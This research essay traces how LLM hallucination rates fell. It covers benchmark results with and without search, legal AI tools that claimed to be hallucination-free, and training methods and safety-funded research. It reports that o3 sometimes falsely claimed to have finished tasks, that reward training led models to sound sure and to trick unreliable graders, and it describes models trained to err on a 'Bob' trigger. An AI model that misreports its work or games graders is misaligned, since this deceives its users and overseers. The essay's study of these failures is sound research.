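| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models nearly stopped inventing sources. Most of the remaining hallucinations are claims that cite real sources that don't support them. On research questions, these make up about half of Opus's hallucinations without search and about three-quarters with it. For GPT-5.2 with search, they make up almost nine in ten. This counts against the claim that buyers will push errors down, because the errors that remain, as in court filings, are the hardest to catch.

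GPT-5.2's weaker result may partly reflect its choice of sources. It more often found research papers, which a specialist might well prefer, while Claude cited encyclopedias far more often. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in unsupported claims. GPT-5.2 couldn't open many of the papers but the judge could, so the model lost points for details it had no way to check. Software that opened PDFs for the model would presumably close some of this gap.

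These rates count a true statement with a misremembered citation as a hallucination, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. A model without search also has to produce every citation from memory, which ordinary users seldom ask it to do. Some of the fall from 60% to 30% therefore comes from the ability to look up citations. Even so, a correct citation is a large part of what makes an answer usable for a doctor or lawyer who has to check it.

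The judge is good enough to support the main results. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether the source was correct and 88% about whether it supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other on about 93%. Mistakes at that rate couldn't produce a fall from 84% to 30%. But the comparison covers only two models, because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned, and the openly available models had no built-in search.

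Recent OpenAI models fail on fewer than 2% of the summaries in Vectara's test, which measures only the last step, compared with around 30% or more of claims on HalluHard with search. Much of this gap must come from the work the test leaves out: choosing sources, getting their full text and making detailed claims about them over several turns. Part of it may also come from the detector. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara reports that it built a new judge because existing methods of detecting hallucinations had limitations. The judge uses a language model given examples that people have labelled, and it covers question answering and turning data into text as well as summaries.

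Long conversations add errors that search doesn't necessarily fix. A model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so its earlier answers, including any mistakes, become another source for the next one. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references that models gave in the first turn reappeared in later turns. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three subjects with citations but fell in programming, because conversations there tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

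One of HalluHard's researchers, Maksym Andriushchenko, acknowledges financial support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds much AI safety research. Safety funding may therefore have helped support HalluHard, the best public comparison of models with and without search, although the paper appeared more than three years after companies began selling models with search.

### When sellers promised a cure

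Companies that sell legal research software presented retrieval as the solution to invented court cases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that its method avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. They wrote just over 200 legal questions, some with a false premise, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on about 43%.

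These figures suggest that retrieval removed between a quarter and three-fifths of the errors, though this is a rough estimate because the products also differed from GPT-4 in other ways. A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a product was useful. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI had the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions correctly, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%.

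The mistakes show why a database of genuine law isn't enough to prevent errors. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, from a 1992 Supreme Court case, as current law, although the court had overruled that case in 2022. The case is real and closely matches the question, so a search engine is likely to return it. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, when she had in fact joined the majority, and made up a reason for her dissent.

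The phrase "hallucination-free linked citations" can be defended if it means only that each link leads to a real case, and HalluHard's results suggest that retrieval comes close to achieving this. But a lawyer reading the advertisement could easily take the phrase as a promise that the answers contain no hallucinations.

HalluHard reuses 200 of the Stanford study's questions. In 2026, about a third of the claims Claude Opus 4.5 made on HalluHard's legal questions still failed with search on. The two studies count different things, so this doesn't rule out improvement in between.

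Buyers had little chance of learning any of this before they paid. Thomson Reuters at first denied the researchers access to Westlaw's AI tool, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. After they published their first results, the company let them use the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

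## How much did changes in training contribute?

Changes in training probably explain most of the fall in hallucination that web search can't. When OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessors on ordinary conversations, both generations could search, so most of the difference must have come from how OpenAI trained the newer models, including how well it taught them to use search. It's much harder to say what each change contributed, because companies rarely publish results for a model trained without one of the changes. Part of the improvement in 2025 came from undoing damage that earlier training had done.

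### Larger models and more text

The simplest change is to train a larger model on more text. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, had 175 billion of them. A larger model can store more facts, and more text repeats more facts often enough for the model to learn them.

A model's size seems to matter a lot for how much it knows. In the GPT-5 family, the full reasoning model answers five times as many SimpleQA questions correctly from memory as the nano version does. The two may differ in other ways, but size is the obvious reason for so wide a gap.

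Knowledge of this kind barely grew between model generations. SimpleQA accuracy rose by two points from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main and by one point from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. Extra knowledge therefore explains little of the fall in hallucination that OpenAI announced in August 2025. Scale probably mattered more between 2022 and 2024, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 leaves out the model's size, so outsiders can't compare growth in size with growth in accuracy.

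### Learning from human ratings

GPT-3 knew a great deal and still made things up constantly, partly because OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
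2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. OpenAI trained the main model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Here the reward was the second model's score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

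The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores it gives to answers A and B, it predicts that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The match is never perfect, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

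On tasks where the answer should contain only information the user had supplied, GPT-3 added invented content 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. These figures measure faithfulness to a text. Summaries, questions about a supplied text and requests to extract details made up only about 9% of the customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested truthfulness about the world with TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

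OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives separate hallucination figures for each stage of training. Its figure for the finished model is slightly lower than the paper's.

| | GPT-3 | After imitating written answers | After learning from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
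| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

On the first measure, all the improvement came from imitating the contractors' answers, and learning from ratings undid more than a quarter of it. On the second, imitation brought no improvement and learning from ratings nearly doubled the score. One possible reason for the loss on the first measure is that OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness first when their judgments would be used for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A summary can look more helpful with an extra detail. Ouyang and colleagues had so few ratings that they pooled three sizes of model to get these figures, and the difference between 7.8% and 17.2% may be partly noise.

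According to the announcement, these stages also used less than 2% of the computing power and data that pretraining used. With so little data, this training can't have taught the model many new facts, and it mostly changed how the model used the facts it already had.

OpenAI had an advantage over universities here, because its customers supplied most of the prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks instead, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections leaned towards tasks that are easy to grade, such as classifying texts and answering short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while more than half were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

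### Training on checked facts

Human raters are poor judges of facts because checking a long answer takes time and a fluent falsehood looks the same as a truth. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used software instead of raters to pick the more factual of two answers, and trained the model to prefer it.

Their example is a biography of Yo-Yo Ma. The prompt asks the model for a short life of the cellist, and one of its drafts says that he was born in Paris in 1951, plays the flute and worked with "renowned violinist" Lang Lang. Software turns this into training data in four steps:

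1. GPT-3.5 splits the draft into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris".
2. A small model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with Wikipedia. Paris is right. The year, the flute and Lang Lang's instrument are wrong.
3. The draft's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, so a draft with only these four claims would score 25%.
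4. The software does the same for the model's other drafts and pairs them off. If another draft gets three claims out of four right, it becomes the preferred answer in that pair and the flautist's biography becomes the rejected one.

Ten drafts per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield up to 13,320 pairs without anyone checking a fact by hand. The scoring method is FActScore, the academic test of long answers, used here to produce training data.

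Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model answered it 20 times. If 14 of the 20 answers agreed, the claim scored 70%. This works because models tend to answer more consistently when they are right, although a mistake that a model makes consistently would also score well.

The training itself used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Stanford researchers had published a few months earlier. It skips the separate reward model and works on the pairs directly. For each pair it minimizes

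−log σ( β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)] )

where g(y) is the logarithm of how much more likely the model now makes answer y than it did before this training, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the pairs pull the model away from its starting point. The quantity shrinks as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Compared with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chatbot, a version of Llama 2 trained in this way made 58% fewer errors per claim in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. But this compares a chatbot built for every kind of request with a model trained for one kind. When Tian and colleagues applied their method to the chatbot itself, which is closer to what a company would do, the share of false claims fell by about a third in biographies (from 25.2% to 16.9%) and by about an eighth on medical questions (from 36.4% to 31.8%).

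Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to train the model and to test it, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. But in a test on the older Llama 1, human checkers rated 58% of claims in biographies correct before the training and 85% after it. The training also had drawbacks that a company would notice. GPT-4 judged the retrained model's writing less conversational than the original's on 66% to 78% of a few dozen questions, and some biographies no longer put events in chronological order. All the models had only 7 billion parameters, and Tian and colleagues left larger ones to future work.

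Later researchers refined the use of DPO against hallucination. Ordinary DPO trains the model on the whole preferred answer, including any false sentences in it. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to summaries and builds its pairs from several automatic checks, none of which is reliable alone.

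### Teaching a model when to decline

In Tian's method, the model being trained writes every draft, which avoids a problem with answers written by people. A contractor may write a correct answer using facts that weren't in the model's earlier training. The model can't learn many new facts at this stage, but it can learn to give specific answers whether or not it has the facts to support them. Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* that ordinary training on written answers and ratings often led to more false claims, partly because it introduced unfamiliar knowledge. Replacing the training answers with more factual ones didn't necessarily help.

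In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested the model before training it further. They asked it every question in a training set and compared its replies with the known answers. When the model was right, they added "I am sure" to that example. When it was wrong, they kept the correct answer but added "I am unsure". They then trained the model on the whole set, so it learned to express doubt on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

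Zhang and colleagues used a score out of 100 that is high when a model is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. With the largest of their three models, which had 13 billion parameters, the method beat ordinary training by between 10 and 17 points in three of four comparisons and made little difference in the fourth. With the two smaller models it never gained more than about two points, and it did worse than ordinary training twice. They take the trend as a sign that the method will work better at larger sizes, which is reasonable, though three sizes are few to judge by. The models also kept the habit on a set of questions they hadn't trained on.

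Meta used a similar procedure for a product, its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company questioned the model about passages from the model's training text, scored the answers, and wrote refusals to use as training examples where the model was consistently wrong. Training it to refuse every missed question would also have taught it to decline questions it can sometimes answer. Meta's benchmarks for the finished models cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming, languages, tool use and long documents, but not hallucination or abstention, so the scores don't show how much the refusals helped.

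All these procedures sort questions by whether the model knows the answer, but this sorting misses some errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks the model to choose. Without search and given only the names, recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose wrongly on between 2.5% and 37% of the questions. In many of these cases the model could state the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately, so a test like Zhang's would class that fact as "sure". Hu and colleagues argue that the model follows whichever association was more common in its training text.

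### Why the reasoning models of 2025 got worse

On PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house test, o3 hallucinated twice as often as the earlier o1, and o4-mini three times as often. *Sources*, a post on IEEE ComSoc's technology blog that draws on *New York Times* reporting, describes a similar rise on Vectara's test of short summaries. OpenAI and Google had brought their rates down to 1% or 2%, but o3 reached 6.8% and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, reached 14.3%. Since OpenAI and DeepSeek are unconnected and their models got worse at the same time, the cause is likely to be something the models have in common.

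Reasoning models all relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. During training, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the final answers, and the steps that led to right answers become more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and customers were eager for progress.

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims in total, and so more true and more false ones. That could produce a higher error rate on PersonQA, which counts errors per question, even if the model also gave more right answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 35 wrong. The second has more than twice the error rate but gives 20 more right answers.

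The number of claims o3 made can't fully explain its errors, because it also did badly on measures that allow for that number. In biographies, the share of its claims that were false was about four times GPT-4o's. Extra claims raise that share only if they are less reliable than the rest. They may well have been, if o3 was stating things that a more cautious model would have left out, but that doesn't explain why its training made it less cautious. IEEE ComSoc also relays a finding, first reported by TechCrunch, that chatbots hallucinate more when users ask for short answers. If only the number of claims mattered, short answers should contain fewer errors.

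The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards lucky guesses. If a model has one chance in ten of guessing a date correctly and tries 100 times, about ten attempts succeed. Training strengthens whatever the model did in those attempts, including stating a guess as if it were a fact. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" gets no reward. Over enough problems, this teaches the model to sound sure. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on training with human feedback describes the general pattern, in which optimizing hard for a reward that only approximates what the trainers want at first brings the model closer to their real goal and then moves it further away.

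OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that models can learn to be overconfident or to trick an unreliable grader, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It also noted that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't. Knowing less or writing longer answers would not obviously explain these false claims.

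Researchers outside OpenAI offered two further explanations. Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh told the *New York Times* that models trained in this way focus on one task and start forgetting others. Others suggested that a model reasoning in many steps can make an error at each one, and that these errors add up. The second idea fits later results poorly. GPT-5's reasoning model also works in long chains of steps, but it made far fewer errors than o3. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less with reasoning on than off. These results seem to support an OpenAI spokeswoman's statement at the time that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models".

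The account based on rewards explains the most, including the extra unreliable claims and the false reports of finished work. But it remains an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of o3 trained with and without a reward for abstaining.

If the account is right, commercial demand helped cause both the reversal and the repair. Companies turned to this kind of training because it made models better at work that customers would pay for.

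### Rewarding GPT-5 for admitting failure

OpenAI's repair was to change what earned a reward. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't do them. The company chose three settings in which earlier reasoning models had been especially prone to pretending:

- **Programming:** the task contained an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access, missing hardware or sheer size.
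- **Broken tools:** the question required a tool such as web browsing, and OpenAI had disabled the tool or made it return error codes.
- **Missing information:** OpenAI removed something the request depended on, such as the image that a question was about.

It then counted how often the finished model misrepresented what it had done. The rates were about two-thirds to nine-tenths lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. When the browsing tools were broken, for example, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. On impossible programming tasks, gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

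These are among the largest improvements in any of OpenAI's published figures, and their size makes it very likely that the new rewards caused much of them. However, the tests closely resemble the training, so the results mainly show that the model learned to do what OpenAI trained it to do. The best available check on whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of questions is AbstentionBench, whose questions are unanswerable in many other ways. The gain on that benchmark was only nine points.

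The improvement also didn't last, since GPT-5.2, released four months later, did much worse than GPT-5 on questions about missing images. Perez-Beltrachini's point about forgetting may apply better here than to o3, because each new round of training can weaken habits learned in an earlier one.

OpenAI mentions only gpt-5-thinking when it describes this training. Yet the fast model, gpt-5-main, also made far fewer major errors than GPT-4o in ordinary conversations, so some other change must have produced that improvement. It did no better than GPT-4o on long answers from memory, so it hadn't become generally more careful about facts. Better searching is the most likely cause, since OpenAI states that it trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and tested ordinary conversations with browsing on. It doesn't describe how it trained them to browse or what it rewarded.

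### Which methods came from universities, and what recipes hide

The next table lists where researchers first published each method, or an early version of it, and whether a company is known to have used it in a product.

| Change in training | Published by | Known use in a product |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models, more text | Mainly companies | All major models |
| Learning from human ratings | OpenAI and DeepMind (2017), for robots and games; OpenAI for following instructions (2022) | OpenAI's models, in some form |
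| Training on checked facts | Stanford and the University of North Carolina (2023) | Not mentioned in the GPT-5 system card |
| Declining questions the model can't answer | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Illinois (2023) | Meta's Llama 3 (2024), by a similar procedure |
| Rewards for admitting failure | OpenAI (2025) | GPT-5's reasoning models |

Companies have the stronger claim to credit for the training methods whose use is documented. OpenAI had pursued alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend, for several years before InstructGPT. It says InstructGPT was the first time it applied that research to a product. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay about the effects of that work, credits ChatGPT to the team of John Schulman, who worked on reinforcement learning and helped build InstructGPT.

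The universities' work depended on the companies at almost every step. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to separate the claims in a text and Meta's Llama as the model to improve. Their version without Wikipedia relied on a 2022 finding by Anthropic researchers that large models can predict fairly well whether their answers are correct. The universities contributed cheap methods that anyone could copy, and public evidence that they worked on small models. Meta's procedure appeared about eight months after Zhang and colleagues published theirs, and is similar enough that Meta may have borrowed the idea. But Meta may also have thought independently of testing a model before teaching it to decline questions.

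A company could have used any of these methods without saying so. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) finds that the public documentation of OpenAI's models has become less detailed as the models have become more widely used. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came with long research papers, while later models came with system cards, product pages and release notes that are hard to compare. GPT-5's system card says little more about its training data than that it included public text from the internet, material from partners, and material from users and hired trainers.

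Companies don't always train their models with the methods they publish. According to a footnote in OpenAI's 2022 announcement, the InstructGPT models it was selling were trained on the same human ratings with a "similar but slightly different" method. Many researchers missed this. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected an earlier essay that had attributed a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't used to train it.

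OpenAI published InstructGPT's scores before and after each training stage, so outsiders can see that one stage reduced invented content and the next brought some of it back. For GPT-5 it published scores only for finished models. Outsiders cannot tell whether it trained them on checked facts, as Tian and colleagues did, or how much of the fall in false claims would remain without the rewards for admitting failure.

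## What did research funded for AI safety contribute?

Research funded for AI safety contributed definitions, some early tests and evidence about what models know, but no company is known to have built a method from it into a product by 2025. TruthfulQA, the best-known test from the AI safety community, gave companies an early way to measure whether their models repeated falsehoods. People worried about AI risk had more influence on products by working at OpenAI, where they helped build WebGPT and InstructGPT.

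### What Open Philanthropy asked for

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the US funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, published its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. Anyone could apply until January 2022 for up to $1 million over up to two years. Owain Evans, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the part on truthful and honest AI. He wanted projects that defined truthfulness and honesty, built tests for them, or improved them in models without making the models worse at other tasks.

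Evans defines a *truthful* system as one that avoids stating falsehoods, and an *honest* system as one that asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it answers "round" to do well in a science quiz. Truthfulness doesn't require knowledge, since a system can decline to answer. Evans admits that it's unclear what belief means for a language model. If GPT-3 can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no", it's hard to say whether GPT-3 itself knows the answer.

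By these definitions, a hallucination is always a failure of truthfulness, but it is a failure of honesty only if the model internally represented the statement as false or as a guess. Much of the research that followed investigated whether models have such representations.

Evans gave two reasons for the work. One was alignment: people may be unable to judge what an advanced system's actions will lead to, but if the system reports the consequences accurately, its trainers can use those reports when deciding what to reward. The other was the benefit to society. Truthful systems could add to human knowledge and help organisations that don't trust each other to cooperate, whereas untruthful ones could deceive people cheaply, with a different lie for each person. Customers' complaints about wrong answers were not among his reasons, which makes it striking how closely his list of promising techniques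 matches what companies later did:

- training on texts chosen for high standards of accuracy, or annotated to explain why statements are true or false
- combining models with retrieval
- reinforcement learning from human ratings, with truthfulness as one of the criteria
- training models to state how sure they are, for example by adding "40% confidence" to a claim, in a way that matches how often they are right
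- games, such as a debate before a judge, in which a model does better by telling the truth

The match is weak evidence of influence, because companies were already working on two of the main items. Facebook researchers published retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, and Evans cites their work. OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021, before the deadline for proposals, and announced InstructGPT in January 2022, before Open Philanthropy had awarded any money. Evans described training models to express calibrated uncertainty as relatively unexplored, so outside funding had more room to make a difference there.

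### An early argument about markets

In the same month as the request, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding *negligent falsehoods*, statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. They preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against a model's beliefs. They also worried that a rule against dishonesty would reward systems for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

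"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) considered the objection that competition would provide truthful AI because customers would want it. The paper accepted this as plausible but expected the market to supply too little truthfulness, for three reasons. Research on truthful systems benefits everyone, including competitors who didn't pay for it. Some of the benefit of a truthful system goes to society, through greater trust, and not to the buyer. And customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't notice. The paper compared lying to corruption, which customers also dislike and markets haven't eliminated.

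HalluHard's results support the third reason, because the errors that remain after search are mostly hard to spot. The comparison with corruption fits hallucination less well, because a bribe benefits somebody. Evans and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI systems that choose falsehoods for a purpose, such as closing a sale. An invented birthday does little for a chatbot's maker, so companies presumably have more reason to fix hallucinations than profitable lies.

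### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy awarded the grants in April 2022. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, updated in May 2025 by Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, gives a total of $16,604,737 across all the research areas in the call. It lists eight recipients under "Truthful and honest AI", at Columbia, the Allen Institute for AI, MIT, Stanford, New York University, Berkeley, Cambridge and the University of North Carolina. An earlier version on Open Philanthropy's website lists seven under that heading and gives a total of $14,459,002.

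The amount granted for truthfulness alone is not public. The updated list names 24 recipients, and if all had received the same amount, the eight working on truthfulness would have shared about $5.5 million. If each stayed within the call's limit, those eight received at most $8 million. Either amount would fund a few academic groups for a couple of years.

Safety funding also went to Mohit Iyyer of the University of Massachusetts, one of the researchers behind FActScore, for work on human feedback. Chelsea Finn of Stanford, who received a grant listed under "Other", worked on both direct preference optimization and the study by Tian and colleagues that used it to train models on checked facts. The grants can't always be traced to particular papers, but they supported some of the people who produced the best academic work on factual accuracy.

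### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on questions they are likely to get wrong because they have learned people's false beliefs. For example, if many web pages state that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model trained to predict web text will tend to repeat the claim. The paper calls such errors *imitative falsehoods*. Most other tests of knowledge use questions that models get wrong because they haven't learned enough.

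TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" passes. Because a model could score 100% by never answering, the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative.

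| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False but informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (GPT-3, prompted to be truthful) | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. The model had no internet access, which accounts for part of the gap.

Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 percentage points less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues illustrate this by asking four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer, that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. To check that odd phrasing wasn't the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger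 models did better on those versions.

This result could have mattered commercially, because it suggested that companies couldn't rely on size alone to make models truthful. Lin and colleagues recommended combining scale with prompting, further training and retrieval. Companies took up the test quickly. Lin and colleagues report in an appendix that Anthropic, OpenAI (for InstructGPT and WebGPT) and DeepMind (for Gopher) had all used it. These companies' models did better than the original GPT-3, and the largest sizes were no longer the worst, but size still helped very little. On a straight-line projection, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, though the researchers expected faster progress in practice.

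Later TruthfulQA scores supported the paper's advice about further training. In Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023), chat training raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from about 50% to 64% for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and from 33% to 57% for the smallest. Before chat training, the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones, the reverse of the original pattern. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes the base model as only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the test, with a large gain after post-training.

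By then the test was losing its value. Its questions and answers had been on the web since 2021, so they could have been in newer models' training data. Two external checkers had disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, a problem that matters much more near the human score than at 58%. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option on the multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question, because the true and false options differed in style. Evans and his colleagues then released a corrected version of the test.

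TruthfulQA was designed to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so it also misses most of what people now call hallucination. A model can avoid every misconception on the list and still invent court cases, dissertation titles or citations. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI was reporting factual accuracy with other tests.

TruthfulQA is hard to classify by funder. Its acknowledgements mention access to OpenAI's models but no grants. Hilton worked at OpenAI, and Lin and Evans worked at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for work on catastrophic risks. Safety funding therefore probably paid for some of the work indirectly, but the grants of April 2022 came too late to have contributed.

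### Do models know when they are guessing?

A company can train a model to abstain from guessing if the model's internal workings distinguish facts it has learned from guesses. Otherwise, the training would mostly teach it to refuse at random. Two studies in 2022 found encouraging evidence that models make this distinction.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, by the same three researchers as TruthfulQA, describes training GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and state its confidence, such as "61%" or "medium". The target confidence was based on GPT-3's own accuracy on each type of question, so it was low for types the model usually got wrong. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidence still matched its accuracy moderately well on multiplication, division and questions with several right answers. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published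 in 2023, also derives its labels from the model's own successes and failures. Arithmetic is a narrow test, though, because a model may learn that questions with large numbers are hard, which wouldn't help it judge whether it knows someone's birthday.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested a wider range of tasks in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They measured two things:

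- The model proposes an answer, and the researchers then ask it how likely that answer is to be true. Larger models judged themselves better, and showing a model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further.
- The researchers train the model to predict, before it answers, whether it knows the answer at all. This carried over partly to new kinds of task, but the probabilities there were often too high or too low.

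Anthropic paid for the work. Its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Good Ventures, and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to AI safety research, but they were buying shares in the company, so this counts as safety-motivated company work.

The clearest documented use of these findings is academic, in Tian and colleagues' training without Wikipedia, but commercial use is plausible. Anthropic claimed that Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 and was much more likely to admit uncertainty than to give a wrong answer. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic achieved this. OpenAI had a good signal of when GPT-4 was likely to be right. According to its GPT-4 report, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exams, though post-training weakened the match.

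### Probes for truth inside models

A model's statements may not reliably show what it has learned, so some researchers instead studied its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A *probe* is a small program trained to infer a fact from those numbers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a probe without telling it which statements were true. They took a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and gave the model the question with "yes" as the answer and again with "no". The probe turns each version's activations into a probability that the answer is true, and training minimises

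[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. The hope was that few features of a text other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the unsupervised probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the models, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. But a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7% on average, so the unsupervised probe missed much of what a probe could detect. It also only sorts statements into two groups, without identifying which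 group is true, and the researchers scored it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Open Philanthropy supported this work through a fellowship for Collin Burns, and Dan Klein, another of the researchers, was one of its grantees for research on truthfulness. Burns and his colleagues were thinking about future systems that might learn to lie to the people who evaluate them, and saw their work as a proof of concept.

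The probe was less dependable than it first appeared. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), from researchers at Google DeepMind, showed that methods of this kind tend to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. When the researchers added an irrelevant word at random to the end of each statement, the probe often learned to detect that word. Follow-up work with safety funding focused on deliberate deception. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), partly funded by Open Philanthropy, describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, and probes that could still recover most of the models' latent knowledge.

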